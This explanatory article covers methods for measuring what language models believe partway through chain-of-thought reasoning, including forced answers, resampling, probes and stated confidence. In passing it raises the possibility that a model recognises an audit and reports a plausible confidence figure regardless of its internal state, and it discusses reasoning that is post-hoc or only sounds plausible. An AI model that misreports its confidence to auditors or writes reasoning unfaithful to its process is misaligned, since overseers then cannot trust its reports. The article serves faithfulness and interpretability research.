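# Measuring what language models believe during chain-of-thought reasoning

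## What could a model believe halfway through its reasoning?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Many current models write hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers have begun to ask what a model believes about the answer at different points in this reasoning, including whether it has settled on an answer long before it gives one, and whether someone reading the reasoning could tell. This matters partly for AI safety, because if the reasoning shows how a model reaches its decisions, people can check it for deception or bad logic.

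Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the most ambitious version of this project, a "thought logging" system that would record all of an AI system's attitudes over time, including its degrees of belief. Existing measurements are much narrower. They typically track how strongly a model favors each of a few possible answers to one question. Even in this narrower setting, "belief" can refer to several different quantities, and some apparent disagreements between studies are about which one to measure.

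### Tokens, activations and chains of thought

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, through a mechanism called attention, and then transforms each token's vector with a small neural network (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The vectors at every stage are called the model's activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses h_t^(ℓ) for the vector at token position t and layer ℓ. A model with 60 layers has 60 such vectors for every token.

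From the last layer's vector at the last token, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "60 × 100 =" a decent model puts nearly all the probability on "6000" and next to none on "banana". (Real tokens are often shorter than a whole number or word.) Software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting named temperature governs how much chance enters the pick: at zero the software always takes the likeliest token, and at higher values less likely ones get through more often. The probability of a whole passage y after a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

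P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation that can go into any single token. Writing down intermediate results can help, partly because the model can build on them when it computes later tokens. The text between the question and the final answer is called the chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* dates it to 2022, when people found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just a request to think step by step. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a chain of thought without such prompts because their developers trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs which score well). Researchers still disagree about whether the text reflects the process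 that produces the answer.

### One sum, four readings

An arithmetic question from *Measuring Beliefs of Language Models During Chain of Thought* (Sosis, 2025) illustrates the ambiguity. The question asks what you get if you add 10 to 50, multiply by 100, and divide by 50. The options are 110, 120 and 210, and the right answer is 120. Suppose a model has written that 50 + 10 = 60 and that 60 × 100 = 6000, but has not yet divided. The question and these two lines together are a prefix. Four researchers each measure the model's belief in 120 at this prefix in a different way, and get the following fictitious readings.

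| Reading | What it estimates | Value for 120 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | How likely the model is to answer 120 if someone stops it here | 0.45 |
| Resampled answer distribution | How often the model ends at 120 if it continues from here | 0.95 |
| Probe | How strongly the activations here point to 120 as the coming answer | 0.36 |
| Stated confidence | What the model writes when someone asks how likely 120 is to be correct | 0.80 |

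These measurements can all be right. When the model is forced to answer, it can't write out the last division, so it has very little computation in which to get from 6000 to 120 and then to the matching option. Blind guessing would give 0.33, so a probability of 0.45 might reflect a partly successful attempt. The resampled value is high because the remaining step is easy when the model can write it out. A value of 0.95 means the model is very likely to reach 120 from this point, which doesn't require anything inside it to represent 120 already.

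The probe is a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from activations, and its 0.36 is barely above chance. The activations may contain almost nothing about the answer yet, or they may contain it in a form this classifier cannot detect. Sosis therefore treats probes as a lower bound on the information a model has about its coming answer, and resampling as a rough upper bound, since a model can hardly predict its answer better than the prefix determines it. The stated 0.80 is text the model generates, and training shapes how models write about confidence. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* also raises the possibility that a model could recognise an audit and report a plausible figure regardless of its internal state.

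Two measurements can contradict each other only if they measure the same quantity. For example, if two wordings of the demand for an immediate answer gave 0.45 and 0.90, it would be hard to justify calling either number the model's belief.

### The probability of being right and the probability of being chosen

Philosophers usually treat belief as an attitude towards a proposition, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces it. In the table, stated confidence concerns whether 120 is correct, while the other readings concern whether the model will answer 120. These are different propositions, and their probabilities differ when the chain contains a mistake. Suppose the model had written 10,500 where it should have written 6,000. Dividing by 50 then gives 210, which is one of the options, so a model that divides properly from there will choose 210 with probability close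 to 1, even though the probability that 210 is correct is zero.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, make the same distinction formally, separating the likelihood of a response, P(y | x), from confidence, which they define as the probability that the answer is correct given the question and the response. Answer tokens can be highly likely after incorrect working, as in the slip above. In practice, though, the two quantities are related. With small open models on maths problems, Ma and colleagues found that token probabilities averaged over the whole response were better calibrated than those of the answer tokens alone for every pairing of model and dataset, although some confidence intervals overlapped. A perfectly calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 0.80, and likewise for every other value.

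They also tested a measure that combines questioning the model with reading its token probabilities. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and computes P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) from the next-token distribution. This gives a probability that the answer is correct without requiring the model to write a number.

The confidence a model states can be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write* (2026), six frontier models attempted the narrow task in the title and stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V4's confidence barely varied between items, averaging 88.0 with a standard deviation of 5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. The stated number was a better guide to which model had produced it than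 to whether the answer was correct. One narrow task can't establish how models behave on arithmetic, but these results mean that a single stated confidence of 0.80 could mostly reflect the numbers a model habitually gives.

### Entropy and divergence

A reading over three options is a probability distribution, and two standard quantities summarise such distributions. Entropy measures how spread out one is:

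H(X) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over the options a and the unit is the bit. It is zero when one option has all the probability, and for three options it cannot exceed log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. Take the forced answer and let the remaining 0.55 split evenly between 110 and 210. Then H = 0.45 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.275 × 1.86, which comes to 1.54 bits. By this measure the model, if someone stops it, is almost as undecided as it could be. Entropy takes no account of which option is in front, or of whether that option is correct. A model that is sure of 210 has low entropy too.

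Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ (P(a) / Q(a)).

One can think of the divergence as the information gained in moving from Q to P. If the chain goes on to answer 120, the final distribution P puts probability 1 on that option and the other terms are zero, so the forced-answer distribution was still log₂ (1 / 0.45), or 1.15 bits, from the outcome. The resampled distribution was 0.07 bits from it. Swapping P and Q would make the divergence infinite, because the final distribution gives zero probability to options that had some probability in the earlier one.

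Sosis uses divergence to measure how far a reading has moved from total uncertainty and how far it still has to move by the end of the chain. For the first measurement, Q is the uniform distribution over n options, and the formula reduces to log n − H(X). This gives 0.04 bits for the forced answer in the example.

### What would entitle a reading to the name

Boppana and colleagues use "belief" for an answer that researchers can extract partway through the model's reasoning, either with a probe or by forcing the model to answer early. This is fine as a working usage, but Herrmann and Levinstein set a stricter standard. Economists can elicit people's honest beliefs by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. Nobody can pay a language model, though, and it is unclear that it would care. Researchers do have complete access to the model's internals, so Herrmann and Levinstein look there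 for a representation of truth. They propose requirements that this representation should meet, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. The representation should mostly be right about facts that we have good reason to expect the model to know, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But a representation can meet this requirement by accident, because on any usable test set other properties coincide with truth, such as being something that most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein had already found an example in probes that earlier researchers built to separate true from false statements about common facts. The probes were over 80% accurate, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

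This requirement is harder to apply in the middle of a chain of thought. A probe for the final answer counts as accurate when it predicts what the model will choose, so after the slip to 10,500, an accurate probe would predict 210. The probe would have found information about what the model will do, which need not be a representation of what is true.

Coherence requires that the degrees of belief roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations of sentences. In the arithmetic example, the degrees for 110, 120 and 210 should add up to 1. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) applies this kind of test to stated confidence by adding up what models assign to four mutually exclusive options and comparing the total with 100%. It also reports that models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared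 as their own than when it appeared as the user's, although who proposes an answer doesn't affect whether it is correct. In one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answer appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's. Passing such tests would not be enough, since a measure of whether most Westerners believe a sentence could also be coherent across many sentences.

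Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects, so a probe that works on sums also works on the locations of cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is largely meant to help the people doing the measuring, and that there is some weak evidence against it. In work by Marks and Tegmark, the direction in activation space that separated true from false differed even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Uniformity seems the most negotiable of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, and they expect its form to change as decoding methods improve.

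The use criterion requires that the model draw on the representation to produce its output. Researchers test this by altering the activations and observing whether the model's behaviour changes. If they push the activations from "120" towards "210" and the final answer stays the same, the model probably doesn't use the representation that the probe found. Testing use in general is harder, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both rely on true beliefs but act on them quite differently.

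These conditions all apply to a belief at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open how beliefs should relate from one moment to the next, saying only that it may be reasonable to ask for some stability within a single run.

### Belief as a way of describing behaviour

Some sceptics reject attempts to measure a language model's beliefs because, they say, it merely predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet it has produced animals that track the truth in some domains. The reply is sound, but it shows only that models *could* have beliefs.

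Other critics are willing to say that a model believes something, but doubt that the belief has to correspond to anything inside the model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* calls the search for inner states that could constitute beliefs "representationalist". On the rival view, "the model believes 120" is a compact description of what the model does, and the only test is whether the description predicts well. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, hold that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. Others use the description because it is convenient and make no further claim.

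Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments) and made 16 differently worded requests about each case. Some requests asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. Their statistical model assumes a single hidden number z between 0 and 1 for each case, with a higher z making one of the two actions more likely. They tested whether a z inferred from some of the responses predicted the others. For highly capable models it did, with a concordance index (a measure of how often the predictions rank outcomes in the right order) of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number brought no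 detectable improvement.

The result is informative because the description is restricted to one number with a fixed direction of effect. Wilder argues in an essay of his own that predictability alone is too weak a test, because any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. The description can fail only if it assumes that the agent acts more or less sensibly on what it believes.

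On this approach, a stated probability is a measurement of belief, which may be good or bad. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues (2026) found that on medical diagnosis tasks these probabilities often missed information that guided the model's decisions, though the strongest models' probabilities missed little. Smolin and Wilder report that for the best models, one stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive performance of z. This is compatible with the poor performance of stated confidence in the seventeen-year-old study, because a number can predict what a model will do without reliably indicating whether the model is right.

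Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" instead. Quanta Magazine recounts a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that researchers who label part of a program "UNDERSTAND" assume what they need to show. He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they can still convince anyone that it understands.

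In the arithmetic example, if every bet and decision the model makes when stopped after 6000 fits a z of about 0.45, then on the behavioural view it has a belief of 0.45 in 120, whatever the probe finds. Herrmann and Levinstein would not call this a belief until someone had located a representation that the model uses.

Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which piece of reasoning preceded the request. The same model can therefore reach different beliefs about the same question, and a belief measured halfway through depends on both the model and the reasoning written so far.

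## What does the model answer if it is stopped and asked?

Researchers can follow a belief as it develops by measuring it at several points in a single fixed chain of thought. The simplest way is to force an answer at each point and compare it with the answer the model gave without interruption.

### Forcing an answer

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe a version of the procedure for multiple-choice questions. They let the model write its whole chain and its answer. They have told it to put each step on its own line, so the chain splits easily into steps s₁, …, s_T. The prefix at step t is the question x with the first t steps:

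c_t = [x, s₁, …, s_t]

They append the words "Final Answer:" to the prefix and run the model once, without letting it write anything. The run gives a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. They keep only the logits z of the option labels (A, B, C and so on) and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1:

q_t(a) = exp(z_t(a)) / Σ exp(z_t(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b. With a reasoning model there is one more thing to do. Its chain sits in a separate block, and the researcher has to insert the marker that closes the block before appending the answer prefix. Otherwise the model may simply carry on reasoning.

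The last step, normalising, discards the total probability the model gave to the options. Suppose that after "Final Answer:" the model gives 0.20 to A, 0.06 to B, 0.04 to C, and the other 0.70 to tokens that are not options, perhaps because it is starting a sentence instead. The normalised values are 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13, the same as for a model that put all its probability on the three options in those proportions. The total before normalisation, here 0.30, is therefore worth reporting too.

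Yu and colleagues' method also requires options that differ in their first token. In the earlier sum, the options 110 and 120 both begin with the token "1" if the model splits numbers into digits. Labeling the options with letters avoids this problem, but the model then has to match its result to a letter. Researchers can instead multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in each answer. Both approaches require the logits, which open models provide but many commercial services do not.

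The model's answer before any reasoning (t = 0) often serves as a baseline. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) approximates the model's internal beliefs with the probabilities of its direct answers, and studies how these beliefs affect both the reasoning that follows and the final answer.

### Questions without options

When a question has no fixed options, the researcher can let the model write a short answer after the prefix using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This shows whether the forced answer matches the eventual one. It doesn't show how much more likely that answer was than the alternatives, so a model that gives 120 a probability of 0.51 looks the same as one that gives it 0.99.

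Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and would answer 210 with probability 0.40, 120 with probability 0.32 and 110 with probability 0.28. The first digit is 1 with probability 0.60, so greedy decoding picks 1, then 2, and outputs 120 instead of 210.

The other option is to draw several short answers at random and count them. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They drew ten answers to each question at step 0, before any reasoning, used GPT-4o-mini to group the answers that meant the same, and computed the entropy of the groups. For example, five answers of "Cambridge" and two of "London" give 0.86 bits. The same method works at any prefix.

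Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the distribution of answers. An answer with probability 0.05 will be missing from all ten about 60% of the time. The entropy also depends on another model's judgement of which answers mean the same thing. The answers have to be short so that the model doesn't continue reasoning after it is stopped.

### Early answering in 2023

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues described an early version of this test, which they called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They applied it to a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 chains for each problem. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by present standards. They cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, asked for "the single, most likely answer", and wrote the start of the model's reply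 so that the next token had to be an option letter. Then they recorded how often this forced answer matched the answer after the complete chain.

One measure is the area above a curve that plots how often the forced answer matches the model's final answer against the share of the chain provided. The area is zero if the two answers always match, and it grows the longer they differ.

| Task | Area over the curve | Change in accuracy from the full chain (percentage points) |
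|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 0.26 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | +0.8 |

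The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks at the bottom and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. The area was only weakly related to how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers but improved accuracy by only one point, so the model was evidently changing right answers to wrong ones almost as often as the reverse.

The results also depended on the model. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues checked this with addition problems of 2 to 16 numbers, where the model wrote an integer instead of choosing an option. The answers with and without reasoning agreed more often for larger models and for easier sums, probably because a model that can do the sum without writing out the working gives the same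 answer either way. The area therefore measures how hard the task is relative to what the model can do without reasoning, so the figures in the table can't be assumed to hold for current models.

Lanham and colleagues read an early match with the final answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is already settled. They add that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process behind the answer. A match can also happen by chance, since blind guessing among four options matches the final answer a quarter of the time. Or a model might reach the same answer by a hunch when stopped and by working through the problem when allowed to continue.

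They also inserted a mistake into one sentence of the chain, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed. This test ranked the tasks in almost the same order as early answering did. When they replaced the chains with rows of dots of various lengths, accuracy did not rise above what the model achieved with no chain. So for this model at least, the content of the sentences mattered, and extra tokens to compute over did not improve the answer by themselves.

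Later researchers kept the basic design but changed what they recorded. Yu and colleagues recorded the probability of each option, whereas Lanham and colleagues had counted matches. Boppana and colleagues used forced answering alongside probes and a reader of the text on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 671B and GPT-OSS 120B, and often found the final answer well before the end of the chain. The results still depend on difficulty. According to Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), cutting the chain short barely changes accuracy on easy benchmarks but lowers it on hard ones.

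### Reducing the curve to a number

A series of forced answers is awkward to compare across thousands of questions, so researchers summarise it. Suppose a model does the earlier sum in five steps: it adds 10 to 50, slips and writes 10,500 for the product, notices the slip and writes 6,000, divides to get 120, and checks the result. These forced answers are invented:

| Prefix | 110 | 120 | 210 | Leading answer |
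|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (question only) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 210 |
| 1 (adds) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 120 |
| 2 (slips) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 210 |
| 3 (corrects the slip) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 120 |
| 4 (divides) | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 120 |
| 5 (checks) | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 120 |

The probability of the eventual answer is the column for 120. Yu and colleagues average it over the steps, leaving out step 0:

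(0.40 + 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.95 + 0.98) / 5 = 0.58

Another measure is the fraction of steps at which the eventual answer leads, which here is four out of five, or 0.80. This is higher than the average because a lead with probability 0.40 counts as much as one with 0.98. Yu and colleagues also try a weighted average that gives step t weight exp(kt/T), where k is a positive constant, so that later steps count for more. With k = 5, the weighted average here is 0.89, and the last step has 64% of the weight.

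The number of switches is how many times the leading answer changes. Here it changes three times, from 210 to 120, back to 210, and to 120 again. The count depends on how finely we divide the chain. If we took readings only at steps 0, 3 and 5, we would find one switch.

The commitment point is step 3, because 120 is the most probable answer from there to the end. Its probability at step 3 is only 0.45, which may seem too low to call commitment. Requiring a probability of at least 0.9 as well moves the commitment point to step 4. Using the first prefix at which 120 leads would wrongly give step 1, because 210 later becomes the most probable answer again.

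For the area under the curve, plot the probability of 120 against the share of the chain completed, with the five steps equally long, and join the points with straight lines:

0.2 × (0.35/2 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.95 + 0.98/2) = 0.51

The area over this curve is therefore 0.49. (Lanham and colleagues measure the area over a different curve, the share of matching answers across many chains.) If progress is measured in tokens, a wordy final check increases the area under the curve even though the forced answers haven't changed.

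All of these quantities except the number of switches depend on the chain's final answer, so researchers can compute them only after the model finishes reasoning.

Which summary to use depends on its purpose. Yu and colleagues used the summaries to predict whether the final answer was right, testing Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured each summary by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen on ARC Challenge, counting the leading answers gave 0.65, the plain average 0.78, and the weighted average slightly more. The entropy of the model's ordinary output gave 0.59.

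Averaging the probabilities may do better than counting partly because it breaks ties. These chains have few steps, so the count can take only a few values, and many right and wrong answers must tie. On a different measure, how well a score picks out errors, counting did slightly better than averaging on the reading-comprehension benchmark for both models. The readings closest to the end had limited value, because by then the model was almost certain of its answer whether or not it was right.

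### Asking for a number

The researcher can also cut the chain and ask the model how confident it is, instead of forcing an answer. The model writes a percentage, so this doesn't require logits. The wording of the question matters because "How likely is it that the answer is 120?" is about one fixed proposition, while "How confident are you in your answer?" is about whichever answer is most probable at that point. After the slip in the example, the model would reply 10% to the first question and 85% to the second if it reported its forced-answer probabilities exactly.

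Telling the model before it reasons that it will have to state a probability can also change the chain, while a question asked only after the cut cannot. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* put the instruction before the chain. The instruction told the model that the two possible answers were in random order, and that its probability would receive a Brier score. It also told the model to choose an answer, state its confidence in it, and convert this to a probability for answer A. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, so the penalty for stating 0.80 is 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. With this instruction, probes could detect the answer earlier in the chain, probably because the model was told to choose before calculating the probability.

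Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied this kind of questioning to a logical problem. They generated part of a chain, cut it off, and asked the model directly for its confidence in the final answer. They hoped to find out which parts of a chain influence the answer and which are fake reasoning that only sounds plausible. A jump in confidence after a sentence would be a good reason to examine that sentence, but it would not show that the sentence led the model to the answer, because a model might favour an answer for some time before writing the sentence that announces it.

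Podolak and Verma tried to find out what a model draws on when it states its confidence as a number. They controlled how long DeepSeek-R1-32B reasoned before it gave an answer and a confidence. They ended the chain of thought when the model had used up its token budget, and if it tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" and let it continue. They used 270 open questions, about half of them mathematical and most of the rest factual.

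Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence barely predicted whether its answer was correct (AUROC 0.56). A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC to about 0.80. Part of this improvement could come from the model getting more answers right, but the factual questions suggest that accuracy doesn't explain all of it. On those questions, 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy (51% before, 53% after) but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

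Podolak and Verma then gave the chains to a separate reader, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers each chain mentioned and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. They used the entropy of this prediction as an uncertainty score. For chains of about 3,400 tokens, the score separated right from wrong answers about as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 for the reader and 0.851 for DeepSeek). They conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty, and that its stated confidence summarises the alternatives mentioned in the text.

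The experiment supports the second half of this conclusion better than the first. Two scores can be equally good at spotting errors and still differ on individual questions, and the rank correlation between these two was only moderate, at 0.57. The reader also had an advantage because Podolak and Verma had instructed DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so the chains contained remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that". Their own sampling results also count against the claim that there is nothing hidden. The entropy of ten short answers, drawn with no reasoning, predicted whether the model's most frequent answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.88. Information about the model's uncertainty was therefore present before it reasoned, but the confidence number it stated didn't reflect that information.

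*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting less like silent thought. A text-only model answers questions about a picture by querying an unreliable vision model, and receives information about how consistent the replies are. The researchers later replayed 2,000 of these conversations and, at every step, asked the same text model for a probability distribution over the possible answers.

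Qwen3.5-122B's average probability for the correct answer rose steadily, reaching 0.44 on everyday scenes and 0.57 on questions about cultural knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B's rose only from 0.25 to about 0.32. But the smaller model's final confidence in its chosen answer was higher than the larger model's, and slightly higher when it was wrong (0.93) than when it was right (0.89). On the everyday scenes, Qwen2.5-7B gave some answer a probability above 0.7 after the first piece of evidence in 46% of conversations, compared with 13% for Qwen3.5-122B.

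Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the small model's numbers follow the instructions. Their prompt told the models to commit at 90% confidence, and 0.93 and 0.89 are close to that. They describe the distributions as the model's self-reported interpretation, which may not match its internal states. The models also wrote down their beliefs during the conversation, so they could read their earlier estimates on replay. The comparison between the two models is still informative, but part of the change it shows comes from new evidence, which a model doesn't receive when it reasons alone about a sum.

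### The trouble with interrupting

All of these readings face the same objection. The researcher demands an answer at a point where the original run had no such demand, and then treats the response as information about that run. The demand may itself cause the model to work out something it hadn't worked out yet. In the original run, the model wrote 60 × 100 = 6000 and its next step was to divide. A forced-answer probability of 0.45 for 120 could come from a quick division that began only at the words "Final Answer:".

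Interruption can also make a reading too low. A chain of thought that breaks off and goes straight to an answer prefix may be unlike the text the model saw in training. Lanham and colleagues found that their rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks, and they thought the unfamiliar input might be the cause. The wording of the prompt that asks for an answer can also affect the reading.

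The first point in the method's defence is that words added after the cut can't change what the model computed before it, so the interrupted and original runs are identical up to that point. A restarted model also has no separate memory of writing the chain, and Amii notes that it can't tell its own reasoning from text that somebody has edited. A forced answer therefore measures what this model can infer from the text so far with very little further computation. Someone who wants to save money by ending chains early needs this measurement.

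The defence supports the claim that an answer was available by step 3, but not the claim that the model had already settled on it and didn't need the remaining steps, because the model may not have inferred the answer until it was asked. The defence gives weaker support to readings of stated confidence, since these also depend on the model's habits of writing numbers.

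## Where does the reasoning end if it is run again from the same point?

In resampling, the researcher keeps a prefix of the reasoning and lets the model continue from it many times at its usual settings, without demanding an immediate answer. The researcher then counts the final answers. If 19 of 20 continuations of the arithmetic chain end at 120, the resampled share of 120 at that prefix is 0.95.

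### What the count estimates

From a prefix c_t, the model reaches answer a with probability

p_t(a) = Σ P(y | c_t),

where the sum runs over every continuation y that ends in a. There are far too many continuations to list, so researchers draw N of them at random and use the share that end in a. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) uses 16 continuations per prefix, with the same temperature and other settings as for the original chain. The settings are part of what this measures. At temperature zero every continuation would in principle be identical, and the share could only be 0 or 1.

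The result estimates the model's distribution over outcomes from that point. A high probability for an answer doesn't mean the model already represents it. Similarly, a pocket calculator halfway through a long multiplication is certain to reach the product but doesn't need to have it stored yet.

Conversely, a model may give the right answer when forced to answer at a prefix, but often reach a wrong one if it continues reasoning from there. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) took 12 prefixes where the forced answer was right but the original chain had ended wrong, and continued each of them 8 times. Half of the continuations ended at the right answer, compared with about 98% from 12 matched prefixes whose original chains had ended right. The paper chose the prefixes by how their chains had ended, so these figures don't show how common such reversals are.

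Resampling can also help judge whether an answer is correct. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) found that when a chain was cut partway and the rest regenerated, the original answer recurred more often if it was correct.

### How many continuations are enough?

If the true probability is p, the standard error of the share among N continuations is √(p(1 − p)/N). When 9 of 10 continuations agree, the estimate is 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.09. With 100 continuations, the error falls to 0.03. The formula fails when all the continuations agree, because it then gives an error of zero. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* uses the Wilson interval, which handles this case better and runs from 0.68 to 1 when 8 out of 8 agree.

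Comparing two prefixes is harder, since both estimates contain error. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, resampled after every sentence to estimate how likely a model was to show some behaviour, such as complying with a request it might refuse. In one example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the estimated probability of complying was 70% when the first sentence began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". They present this as a minor difference in wording that has a large effect. But they drew only ten continuations per prefix, so the model complied in seven of ten and four of ten. The difference of 30 percentage points has a standard error of 21 points, so chance could easily account for it.

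Adding continuations quickly increases the compute needed. Resampling 100 times at each of 100 sentences takes 10,000 continuations. Each covers half the chain on average, so together they take about as much compute as 5,000 full traces. Halving the standard error would take four times as much compute.

### Tokens where the outcome changes

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled at every token to find "forking tokens", where choosing one likely token over another leads to a very different outcome. They used GPT-3.5, which is not a reasoning model, and prompted it to think step by step on six of seven tasks, with 30 questions per task. For each question they generated one chain, the base path. At each position in it, they took up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5%, substituted each in turn, and drew 30 completions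 from each. A second model extracted the final answers. Resampling each base path took about a million tokens.

The outcome distribution at a position averages the outcomes that follow each possible token, weighted by the token's probability. At each position, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far this distribution had moved from its starting point, then fitted a statistical model to these distances to detect abrupt changes.

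One question depended on identifying an actress born on a certain date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia" as the first word of a name. Almost all the probability then shifted to Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. This token's effect is unsurprising, since it begins the answer to the first part of the question. In one of the stranger cases, a maths problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis at a certain point and $504 if it wrote "by" instead.

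They also calculated a survival rate, which is meant to give the chance that no token sampled in the whole text shifts the outcome distribution by more than a threshold. On a question with two answers, the threshold corresponds to one answer's probability moving from 0.50 to about 0.92.

| Task | Questions with an abrupt change | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |
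| LastLetter (joining last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step factual questions) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (writing a story) | 7% | 0.27 |

The two measures differ on CoinFlip. The outcome distribution never changed abruptly along the base paths, but survival was low because the model had some chance of picking tokens that would have led to a different outcome.

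The survival rates may be inaccurate because the formula for the outcome distribution, as written, weights each completion by its own probability. Completions drawn at random already turn up in proportion to their probability, so the formula counts probability twice. A single unusually likely completion could then outweigh the other 29 and make the distributions after two different tokens look further apart than they are.

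Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a person who says "hole" when they meant "hotel" won't change the story to fit, but a language model might. If so, the model has no settled answer before a forking token, and the outcome distribution may be the best description of what it believed at that point.

### Sentences that change the outcome

Most tokens don't carry a step of reasoning by themselves, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled by sentence in *Thought Anchors*. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on ten MATH benchmark problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain and drew 100 continuations at each sentence. The chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so resampling one chain would take around 30 million tokens if the continuations were as long as the text they replaced.

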